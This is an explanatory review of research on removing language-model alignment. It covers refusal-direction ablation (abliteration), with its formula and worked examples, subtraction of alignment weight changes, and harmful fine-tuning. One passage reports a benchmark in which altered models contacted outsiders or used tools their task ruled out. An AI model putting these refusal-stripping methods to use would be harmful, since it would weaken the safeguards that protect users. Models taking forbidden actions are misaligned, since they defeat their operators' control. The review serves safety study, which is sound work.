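# Undoing a Language Model's Alignment Compared with Training It Toward Harm

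## What counts as undoing alignment and what counts as training toward harm

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. A long early stage teaches a model to predict text. Shorter later stages, which researchers call alignment, turn it into an assistant that answers most requests and refuses some, such as a request for help robbing a bank. Alignment is easy to undo. A little further training, or a direct edit to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can produce a model that answers almost anything.

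An aligned model that starts serving harmful requests may have lost what alignment gave it and returned to an earlier condition, or it may have learned something new, which is to serve those requests. We can't tell which from a transcript of its answers. The difference matters for repairing the model, and it bears on whether alignment leaves the underlying model unchanged or changes it throughout.

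### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that opens a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to Florida's governor, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

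According to Lambert, the training that separates these two models has three parts. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations. Preference tuning trains the model toward answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and rewards correct answers.

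Refusal training can be mixed in with a model's other training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, with 2.1 million example conversations followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. About 11,000 of the conversations and 2,200 of the pairs come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset. The model therefore learns to refuse in the same runs that teach it arithmetic and how to behave in a chat, so reversing all of this training would remove those abilities too. The aligned model is the one this training produces, which is helpful and trained to refuse harmful requests.

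### The two definitions

Undoing alignment means removing or reversing what alignment added. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this as inverse alignment. Aligning a starting model p₀ on a dataset produces p₁, and a further operation that uses far less data turns p₁ into p₀′. Whether that operation counts as inverse alignment depends only on how close p₀′ is to p₀. It must satisfy ρ(p₀′, p₀) ≤ ε, where ρ is a chosen measure of distance between two models and ε is a tolerance.

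Looser kinds of undoing remove a component without checking whether the model returns to p₀. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along a direction tied to refusal. Another approach subtracts the alignment difference (the aligned model's weights minus the pretrained model's). Neither method needs harmful answers as a training target or guarantees a return to p₀.

Training toward harm, or harmful fine-tuning, means optimising a model for harmful output. The model may learn to imitate harmful answers that someone else wrote. It can also generate its own answers, which a judge scores, and training then makes the most compliant ones more likely. The objective defines this route, regardless of how the trained model behaves.

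One definition concerns where the model ends up and the other concerns the training objective, so a single training run can satisfy both. For example, Ji and colleagues reversed safety training by fine-tuning on unsafe conversations. Other cases fit neither definition well. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on ordinary data such as general instructions and school mathematics. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, harmful compliance (answering a harmful request with content that serves it) rose by at least ten percentage points. Nobody had set out to remove the models' alignment, and the data did not reward harm. These cases are a useful control because they show how fine-tuning alone affects refusal.

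### Three hypotheses

Perhaps alignment is a removable layer, and undoing it and training toward harm both expose the same model underneath. This idea comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds. A thousand examples can turn a pretrained model into a good instruction-follower, adapters with under one percent of a model's parameters can be enough, and sometimes a well-made prompt is enough without changing the weights. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model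 makes that program short for many otherwise complex tasks. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested.

Those tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so applying the result to refusal is an analogy. A short program also shows only that a model's behavior is easy to change. It doesn't show how the model would behave if someone trained it in the opposite direction.

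Ji and colleagues trained two small pretrained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The more safe training a model had received, the faster its safety score fell at first, before the fall slowed and the score levelled off. They interpret this as the model returning close to its pretrained state. That is plausible, though two models can level off at the same score and still differ in other respects. If the removable-layer hypothesis is right, removing alignment and training toward harm should produce models that agree on every measure, and both should resemble the pretrained model.

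Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong because later training takes a growing share of computing power and teaches behaviour such as long chains of reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, objects more narrowly that the components researchers have tied to refusal in particular models suggest that some refusal is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

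A rival hypothesis is that the two routes produce different models. Removing alignment would leave a model that no longer refuses but is otherwise mostly unchanged, while training toward harm would add a tendency that neither the pretrained nor the aligned model had. Models that comply equally often with harmful requests should then differ on other measures, and the one trained toward harm might misbehave on questions unrelated to its training. The extreme case would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad malicious behaviour.

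The training method may also matter more than the aim. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers general evidence for this. It compared models taught new tasks by imitation with models taught by reinforcement learning and found that, at equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reweights them, which keeps the model close to its starting point, whereas imitation pulls it toward whatever the examples contain. The paper measured closeness by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A curve fitted to this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in language models.

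*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link, a correlation of 0.52. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had learned by reinforcement, the imitator forgot no more than its teacher. So "method" in this hypothesis has to mean the source of the training answers more than the algorithm that processes them. If the hypothesis extends to harm, imitating harmful answers should damage a model much as other imitation does, and rewarding the model's own harmful answers should leave more of it intact. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study harmful aims, so this is an extrapolation.

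The last two hypotheses can both be partly true. Separating them requires one comparison that varies the aim while keeping the method fixed, and another that varies the method while keeping the aim fixed.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer takes that list as input and adds new numbers to it. The running sum is called the **residual stream**. For example, in a toy model with two numbers per token, if the stream is (1, 1) and a layer adds (2, 3), the next layer receives (3, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers per token.

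A list of numbers is also a point in space, and the difference between two points gives a **direction**. Suppose the toy stream averages (3, 4) over harmful requests and (1, 4) over harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the direction r = (1, 0). Researchers find the refusal direction by this kind of subtraction.

**Projection** measures how far a point lies along a direction. For the point c = (3, 4) and the direction r = (1, 0), the projection is c·r = 3. Subtracting (c·r)r from c removes the component along r and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4).

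A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on aligned models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In one example, 0 is the aligned model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received a request about robbing a bank, the score just before its response was 1.02, and the model refused. After brief training on general instructions, the score at that point was 0.52 and the model answered. After training on school mathematics, it was 1.01 and the model still refused.

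A frozen probe, fitted on the aligned model and applied unchanged to the altered one, tests whether the aligned model's readout survives. A new probe fitted on the altered model shows only that the information is still somewhere in the residual stream. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fitted new probes on three models after harmful fine-tuning. In the later layers, these probes ranked a harmful request above a benign one more than 97% of the time. Both kinds of probe measure harm recognition, a model's ability to tell that a request is harmful, and neither shows that the model uses the information when it answers.

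**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses a value in its stream. The researcher copies part of the stream from one model's run into another's and checks whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the aligned toy model has a value of 3 along r and the altered one has 0. The researcher replaces the 0 with 3. If the altered model then refuses again, that is evidence that it had stopped refusing because the value was missing.

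Finally, **centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares sets of activations. It measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts, with 1 meaning the patterns are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. If both models place a robbery request near a fraud request and far from a bread recipe, the score is high, even if the individual activation values differ. If one model moves the fraud request next to the bread recipe, the score drops. CKA can miss a small change along a single direction, and such a change may be what switches refusal off.

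### Four tests of sameness

Comparisons must first match models on their responses to harmful requests, because otherwise any later difference might only mean that one model is less harmful. The scoring needs care, since a broken model that outputs nonsense also never refuses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer that gives low marks to any answer with no usable content, whether or not it is a refusal. Cao and colleagues count refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text separately.

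The next test uses questions unrelated to harm. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) applies all four tests to a single comparison. For this one, it uses benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics, along with personality questionnaires that it treats only as descriptions of what a model outputs. This test bears directly on the removable layer. An assistant that fully returned to the pretrained model would lose much of its conversational skill, so an altered model that still follows instructions well has not fully returned.

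Comparisons of internal activations, by CKA or by probes, depend heavily on which token position is measured. In Cao and colleagues' models, the frozen probe kept 97% to 113% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%. Someone who measured only the second position would conclude that the model was losing the distinction.

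The remaining test is whether the same repair, either a patch or a second round of safety training, works on both models. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave pretrained models safety training of varying lengths, reversed it with unsafe data until the safety score was close to the pretrained baseline, and then trained them for safety again. Models with longer original safety training recovered faster. So models with similar behaviour scores differed internally, and the reversal had left some of the alignment in place. This is evidence against the strict view that alignment is a removable layer, at least for supervised fine-tuning, the only kind of fine-tuning they tested.

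### Why the pretrained model is an imperfect zero point

Some pretrained models already refuse harmful requests, so treating the pretrained model as the condition before alignment, as this section does, is only roughly right. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that pretrained models do not refuse harmful requests, though it found the refusal direction already present in them. The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* then tested three pretrained models on 100 harmful requests and found that the models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

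LLaMA 1 also refused about half the time, often by claiming that it didn't understand or wasn't able to comply. Its training data predates ChatGPT, so ChatGPT refusals leaking into training text may not fully explain this behavior. The prompt also matters a lot. Pythia 12B, another pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare prompt and all of them under one that described a helpful, polite assistant, according to a comment under the post.

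Developers also deliberately shape the starting point. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks succeeded 44% of the time on a standard pretrained model and 11% on one pretrained with safety in mind, both before any assistant training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a fall from 9.89% to 1.01% on a different test. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety measurements because it already incorporates safety alignment. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further stage between raw text and assistant training, with data chosen to jump-start reasoning, so even in a fully documented model, more than one stage could count as "before". For some models, including Qwen 3 32B, the developer has not released a pretrained version.

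A pretrained model also lacks assistant skills, so it may fail to fulfill a harmful request only because it drifts off topic, and its low harmful-compliance score then looks like safety. To address this, Huang and colleagues first gave their models some ordinary instruction training. That makes the models comparable, but it also changes the baseline from a pretrained model to one with a little assistant training. A cleaner baseline is a helpful-only model, an assistant trained to answer every request, with refusal examples left out of its training data.

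## Removing the refusal direction from a model

Abliteration is one of the purest ways to remove alignment, because it involves no further training. If alignment had taught the model little besides refusal, the edited model should match the original in everything except its refusals.

### Erasing and adding one direction

The edit is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers removed each model's refusal direction at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The unedited models had refused nearly all of these requests, but without the direction they refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers also added the direction to the activations while the models read harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too.

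Together the two results support the claim that the direction causes refusal, because refusals stopped when the researchers removed it and appeared when they added it. The experiments do not rule out that another direction has the same effects.

A fall in refusals also overstates the rise in harmful compliance. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that one classifier still labelled 32.3% of the edited models' responses as refusals. A second classifier judged 75.1% of the remaining responses harmful, so about a quarter of the responses that weren't refusals were not harmful.

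### The calculation

Written out, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, taken at one layer and token position, is

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless),

and r̂ is r scaled to length one. The edit changes any activation x to

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂.

Suppose the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 1). Their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average's projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average's projection is 2, and subtracting (1.2, 1.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two results are equal because the averages differed only along r. Abliteration builds this subtraction into the weights, so it applies to every prompt.

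The harmless average also moved, but by less. The edit affects all requests, and if the model uses the same direction for anything besides refusal, it loses that too.

### What the edit does not train

This calculation doesn't reward harmful answers, and it doesn't train the model's knowledge, its recognition of harm or whatever goals it has. Harmful fine-tuning can alter all three, because training adjusts any weight that helps to produce the target answers. Kabir and Tiganj compared the two methods on the same model. Orgad and colleagues found evidence that refusal and harmful answers depend on separate weights.

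Removing the refusal direction uses no training signal, but it could still change whether the model recognizes harm. The direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it could encode both the recognition of harm and the decision to refuse. The edited model would comply whether it failed to recognize harm or recognized it and answered anyway. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier work in which models encoded harm and refusal separately. If that holds generally, recognition could survive the edit. In the toy example, the averages for harmful and harmless requests coincide after the edit, but a real model has many layers and token positions, and the two kinds of request can still differ elsewhere in the residual stream.

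### Behaviour when nobody asks for harm

Giving the edited model a task that contains no harmful request can test whether only refusal changes. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave models the clerical job of reading internal company documents, summarising them and writing a log. The models also had tools for sending email, exporting documents, and changing or deleting files. In 64 scenarios the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine, and 64 matching scenarios contained none. The instructions told the models that nobody would monitor their outputs. Each model went through every scenario five times.

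Keluskar and colleagues counted a run as misaligned if the model contacted an outsider, such as a regulator or a journalist, or used a tool that its task ruled out. They compared four safety-aligned models with altered versions that they describe as abliterated. The table gives percentages of runs in the wrongdoing scenarios, before and after the alteration. The last column is the second minus the first, or the share of runs that were misaligned but had no outside contact.

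| Model | Contacted an outsider | Any misaligned action | Misaligned, no outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4 → 6.9 | 57.8 → 30.9 | 14.4 → 24.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5 → 0.3 | 84.1 → 65.3 | 56.6 → 65.0 |
| Llama 8B | 17.5 → 18.4 | 61.6 → 86.3 | 44.1 → 67.9 |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 7.2 → 5.0 | 52.5 → 64.1 | 45.3 → 59.1 |

Contact with outsiders fell sharply in Gemma and Mistral, fell slightly in Qwen and rose slightly in Llama. Keluskar and colleagues report that data exfiltration and tampering fell in two models and rose in two, but their figures, shown in the middle column, include outside contact. The figures in the last column rose in all four pairs, so the improvement in Gemma and Mistral comes from fewer reports to outsiders. Exfiltration and tampering may still have fallen in those two, because a run that contacted a regulator could also have exported files.

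A larger problem with the comparison is that the altered Mistral and Llama models are releases from Dolphin, a series of fine-tuned assistants, so they may differ from their originals by much more than a projection. The 99% fall in outside contact and the largest rise in misaligned actions both occurred in these two pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the altered Qwen model completed its assigned logging task in 74.8% of all runs, down from 97.3%, which suggests some general damage.

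The remaining model, Gemma, still did its job 93.0% of the time. Its reports to people inside the company also fell, from 51.7% to 23.4% of all runs. The direction may represent a broader reaction to wrongdoing, of which refusal is one result. Results from one model can't establish this, but they suggest that the edit affects more than refusal.

### Self-reports, truthfulness and the quality of answers

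*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B made the model report injected thoughts more often, a side effect with no obvious connection to harm. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's residual stream and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The aligned model said it did in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without. After ablation, those rates rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models gave similar results.

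The researchers hypothesize that later training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial relies on the refusal mechanism. They found some support for this when fine-tuning aligned models to affirm such states also raised detection. The edit also made the abliterated model incoherent at higher injection strengths, so the researchers measured these figures at a lower strength.

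The experiment also shows a difference between the abliterated model and the pretrained one. The pretrained Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer has released versions from each stage of training, the ability to distinguish these trials first appeared after preference tuning. Removing Gemma's refusal direction left this ability in place, so on this measure the abliterated model is less like the pretrained model than its low refusal rate would suggest.

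*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found little change on standard benchmarks apart from a fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that TruthfulQA scores also fell in all seven models they tested. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 61.1 to 52.8. They then searched for a different refusal direction, penalising any change to the model's answers to harmless requests. When they removed that direction instead, the fall was 40% smaller on average. So part of the damage comes from a crude estimate of the direction, which picks up other things along with refusal.

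Some effects of removing the refusal direction show up only in the quality of a model's answers. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared aligned and abliterated models from the same families on defensive code review, where both versions usually gave a usable answer. The aligned Gemma model did better on some broad diagnoses, such as naming the type of weakness, when the prompt used neutral wording. The abliterated one did better at repairs, and in a test on Java programs 32.8% of its patches compiled, against 9.0% for the aligned model. The edited models were public releases, and Li and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a perfectly isolated test of the edit.

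### One direction or several

How much abliteration removes depends on how a model represents refusal, and later work has seriously challenged the original account of this. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions, instead of taking a difference of averages. They counted a direction as a refusal direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without disturbing its answers to harmless ones.

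Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cone-shaped regions of directions that control refusal. Each cone is built from a few perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N and contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two perpendicular directions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

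Perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, which two directions pass only if removing either leaves the other as strongly present as before at every layer. Several directions passed, and removing several of them together from Gemma 2 2B weakened refusal more than removing one, as expected if they belong to separate mechanisms. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not weaken refusal more than removing one.

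Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this search may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because it trained every direction to produce the same target answers. Those answers came from a model with the difference-in-means direction already removed. A direction that can switch refusal off is also not necessarily one the model normally uses. To address this, they showed that adversarial text in the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions, so input alone can affect it.

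Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 reasons models refuse, including hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

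Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the models refused harmful requests more often, they also refused harmless ones more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. A direction derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one derived from requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it is not. To look for a common cause, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. A core group of features recurred across the categories, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few.

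Joad and colleagues' removal experiments are harder to interpret. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, which supports a shared component. They report that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, in which removing the core safety direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals into answers. The evidence for a shared component is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much refusal remains when only the safety direction is removed.

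Much of this dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The claim that one direction is enough to control refusal has held up fairly well, at least in models of the sizes these studies tested, but the claim that refusal consists of one direction has not. An edit can therefore stop a model from refusing while leaving much of the effect of refusal training in place.

### How the model learned to refuse

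What abliteration removes also depends on how the model was trained to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach refusal to each of three pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained one version of each model to imitate safe answers, another to imitate answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a third with a form of preference tuning.

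In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions from plain imitation and preference tuning were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain imitation and preference tuning, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

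Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find which parts of the network affected refusal. In Llama, the largest effect under plain imitation came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from a block that processes each token separately. The Qwen versions relied mainly on such blocks under all three methods, so which component matters most also depends on the architecture.

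Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training objective, but the training data also differed. Preference tuning needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, while plain imitation had 20,000. The version trained with reasoning used the same algorithm as plain imitation but imitated different text. The results of Shenfeld and colleagues also suggest that the data matters, since the source of the training answers mattered more than the algorithm in their experiments.

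Two models can refuse the same requests but store that behaviour differently. Projecting out the refusal direction could then remove most of the refusal mechanism from one model but only a small part of it from the other. To measure this difference, researchers would need to abliterate models that differ only in how they learned to refuse.

### Abliterated models as stand-ins for unaligned ones

These complications matter because researchers have begun to use abliterated models as a baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested whether safety alignment reduces a model's helpfulness more in some languages than in others. It compared four large models with their abliterated versions on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and measured how often a judge model found the abliterated version's answer more helpful. For Gemma 3,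 this rate averaged 19.3 percentage points higher in five other languages than in English, and for Qwen 2.5 it averaged 10.9 points higher. Llama 3.3 showed almost no difference, and for Qwen3 the rate was highest in English.

The researchers justify using an abliterated model as the stand-in mostly by pointing to problems with the alternatives. The pretrained model lacks assistant skills. Developers don't release helpful-only models, which may have had some safety training anyway. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing adds new data, whose quality would affect the comparison, and abliteration avoids that problem.

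Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the edit harms some languages more than others. On ordinary multilingual benchmarks, the gap between the aligned and abliterated versions was nearly the same in every language as in English, with an average deviation of 0.56 to 1.93 points. This is the right check for their purpose because a side effect that affects all languages equally cancels out when they subtract the English figure.

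A second check compared two assistants trained from the pretrained Qwen3 8B, without abliteration. Their training differed only in 20,000 examples, which were ordinary instructions for one and safety data for the other, so the first was never aligned. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% across four other languages, compared with 57.4% and 47.9% for the abliterated Qwen3 32B.

The agreement is weaker support than it appears. Qwen3 is the only family in which English had the highest cost, so the check reproduced the exception but did not test the main result in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. All the safety data was in English, so other languages would probably have had a lower cost even if the stand-in was poor. The two estimates also disagreed about Chinese, where the cost was 16.4 points below English in the trained pair but 1.8 points below it in the abliterated model. Yoon and colleagues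 attribute this to heavier safety training in Chinese in the released model. That is plausible, but an error in the stand-in could produce the same difference.

An abliterated version is therefore a reasonable control for comparing languages within one model, but a poor guide to what the model would have been without alignment. It has had the same instruction and preference training as the original, may keep parts of the refusal mechanism, and has lost some truthfulness unrelated to refusal. When a judge prefers its answer, the cause may be the missing refusal direction or any side effect of removing it.

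## Subtracting the weight changes that alignment made

Abliteration removes one direction and leaves most of alignment's other effects in the weights. A more thorough edit takes away every weight change that alignment made. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained model's weights and θ_A for the aligned model's, the alignment difference is

Δ = θ_A − θ₀,

which is one subtraction for each weight in the model.

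### Task arithmetic

Researchers call calculations with such differences task arithmetic, after *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on a task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones, which gave a task vector τ. They then added multiples of τ to a model of the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ.

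If θ is the pretrained model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 changes nothing. A negative λ moves the weights away from the task.

Subtracting k copies of the alignment difference from the aligned model gives

θ_A − kΔ = θ₀ + (1 − k)Δ.

At k = 1 the last term is zero and the result is the pretrained model. At k = 2 the result is θ₀ − Δ, which is as far from the pretrained model as the aligned model is, but in the opposite direction.

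The literature uses "negation" for subtracting a task vector from either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained one. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) subtracts the vector once from the fine-tuned model and proves that, for the networks it studies, error on the task rises. This subtraction restores the pretrained network, so the theorem means only that fine-tuning had reduced the error. Ilharco and colleagues subtract the vector from the pretrained model, which moves the weights past their pretrained values in the direction opposite to fine-tuning.

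In one of their experiments, GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, produced toxic text 4.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 57% of the time after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Subtracting the weight changes from that fine-tuning (the task vector) from the pretrained model lowered the rate to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning directly on non-toxic comments only lowered the rate to 1.8%, and it did slightly more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. So going past the pretrained model produced the opposite behaviour more effectively than training for it. By the same logic, subtracting alignment's weight changes more than once might produce a model opposed to alignment rather than one that merely lacks it.

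The algebra is exact for weights but not for behaviour, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations, whose outputs do change in proportion to their weights. Adding task vectors worked less well in these approximations, so task arithmetic must rely partly on the nonlinear behaviour of the real networks. Only k = 0 and k = 1 are sure to give a model whose behaviour is already known, so researchers have to measure the behaviour at other values.

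### Helpfulness and safety in one difference

Subtracting the whole difference removes more than safety. For example, a model with two weights might start at (0, 0). Alignment adds a helpfulness part, (3, 0), and a safety part, (0, 2), so the aligned model is at (3, 2) and the difference, Δ, is also (3, 2). Subtracting Δ returns the model to (0, 0) and removes both parts. Subtracting it twice gives (−3, −2).

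Removing only safety would give (3, 0), a helpful-only model. To do this, the researcher must know that the safety part is (0, 2), and Δ does not contain that information. The same (3, 2) could be the sum of (2, 0) and (1, 2), or of (3, 1) and (0, 1). Real models have billions of weights, and one weight may affect both helpfulness and safety.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe this problem in real models, where the difference between the base and aligned models contains both helpfulness and harmlessness because common alignment methods train for them together. They instead fine-tune the aligned model on harmful answers, subtract the resulting weights from those of the aligned model, and treat the difference as the safety vector, reasoning that this fine-tuning leaves helpfulness mostly intact.

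In the two-weight example, harmful fine-tuning would have to move the model from (3, 2) to exactly (3, 0) for the estimate to be correct. If it ended at (2, 0) instead, the estimated safety vector would be (1, 2), which includes some helpfulness. The method assumes that harmful fine-tuning removes safety and does little else, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

### Removal and opposition

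Odds make the difference between removing alignment and opposing it easier to see. Suppose a pretrained model refuses 50% of harmful requests and alignment raises that to 90%. The odds of refusal then rise from 1:1 to 9:1. These figures are close to the averages in the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too*.

Alignment multiplied the odds of refusal by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1, and removing it restores 1:1. Training the pretrained model just as hard against the same reward, so that refusals are penalized as much as alignment rewarded them, would lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, a refusal rate of 10%. Reaching that rate from the aligned model means dividing the odds by 81.

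A model that refuses clearly less often than its pretrained version has therefore undergone more than the removal of its alignment. A model that refuses as often as its pretrained version is harder to classify, because training toward harm could produce the same rate if it stopped early. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found that reversing alignment could make a model more harmful than its pretrained version and could rival direct training toward harm, though not where the aligned models were safest.

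Subtracting the weight change from alignment training does not always reverse a model's behaviour in this way. In *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B Instruct further preference training, then added the resulting weight change to the original model at different strengths, λ. At λ = 0 the model is therefore already an assistant, not a pretrained model. With the weight change from safety training, the model favoured the safe answer over the unsafe one in 53% of cases at λ = 0 and 93% at λ = 1. At negative values the scores became inconsistent, and even large negative values did not make the model fully unsafe.

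A vector for medical expertise behaved differently. The training had ranked expert answers first, general answers second and answers that avoided the question last. At λ = −1.2 the avoidant answer was the most probable in 84% of cases, compared with none at λ = 0, so subtraction had reversed the ranking. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that safety was harder to control because its training data had no graded levels. Another possible reason is that the weight changes that make a model unsafe are not the reverse of those that make it safe.

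The medical vector also affected other subjects. At λ = −1.2, avoidant answers became the most probable in 77% of financial cases and 74% of legal ones. If subtraction can't separate medical from financial expertise, using it to separate safety from helpfulness will probably be difficult.

### Whether harmful fine-tuning retraces alignment

If harmful fine-tuning changed the weights by −cΔ, for some positive number c, it would be the same as subtracting alignment, except that the two methods might change the weights by different amounts.

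Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) base their repair method, *LSSF*, on a similar assumption. It restores refusals to models that lost them during later fine-tuning. Like Bhardwaj and colleagues, they estimate a safety vector by reversing the weight change from harmful fine-tuning. They hold that this vector consists of a small set of safety directions and a remainder that suppresses general ability.

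To look for the harmful component, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but its score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on a reasoning benchmark and from 81.7 to 35.0 for following instructions. They then extracted the safety directions from this weight change and added only those to the original model. The refusal rate was again 98%, but the model scored 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 for following instructions. Most of the damage therefore came from weight changes that weren't necessary for the extra refusals.

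This is good evidence that a safety vector can contain other things, but much weaker evidence about the assumption, because the vector in this test came from extra safety training. Both of the paper's main models were also instruction-tuned from the start, so the experiments never compare harmful fine-tuning with the path back to a pretrained model.

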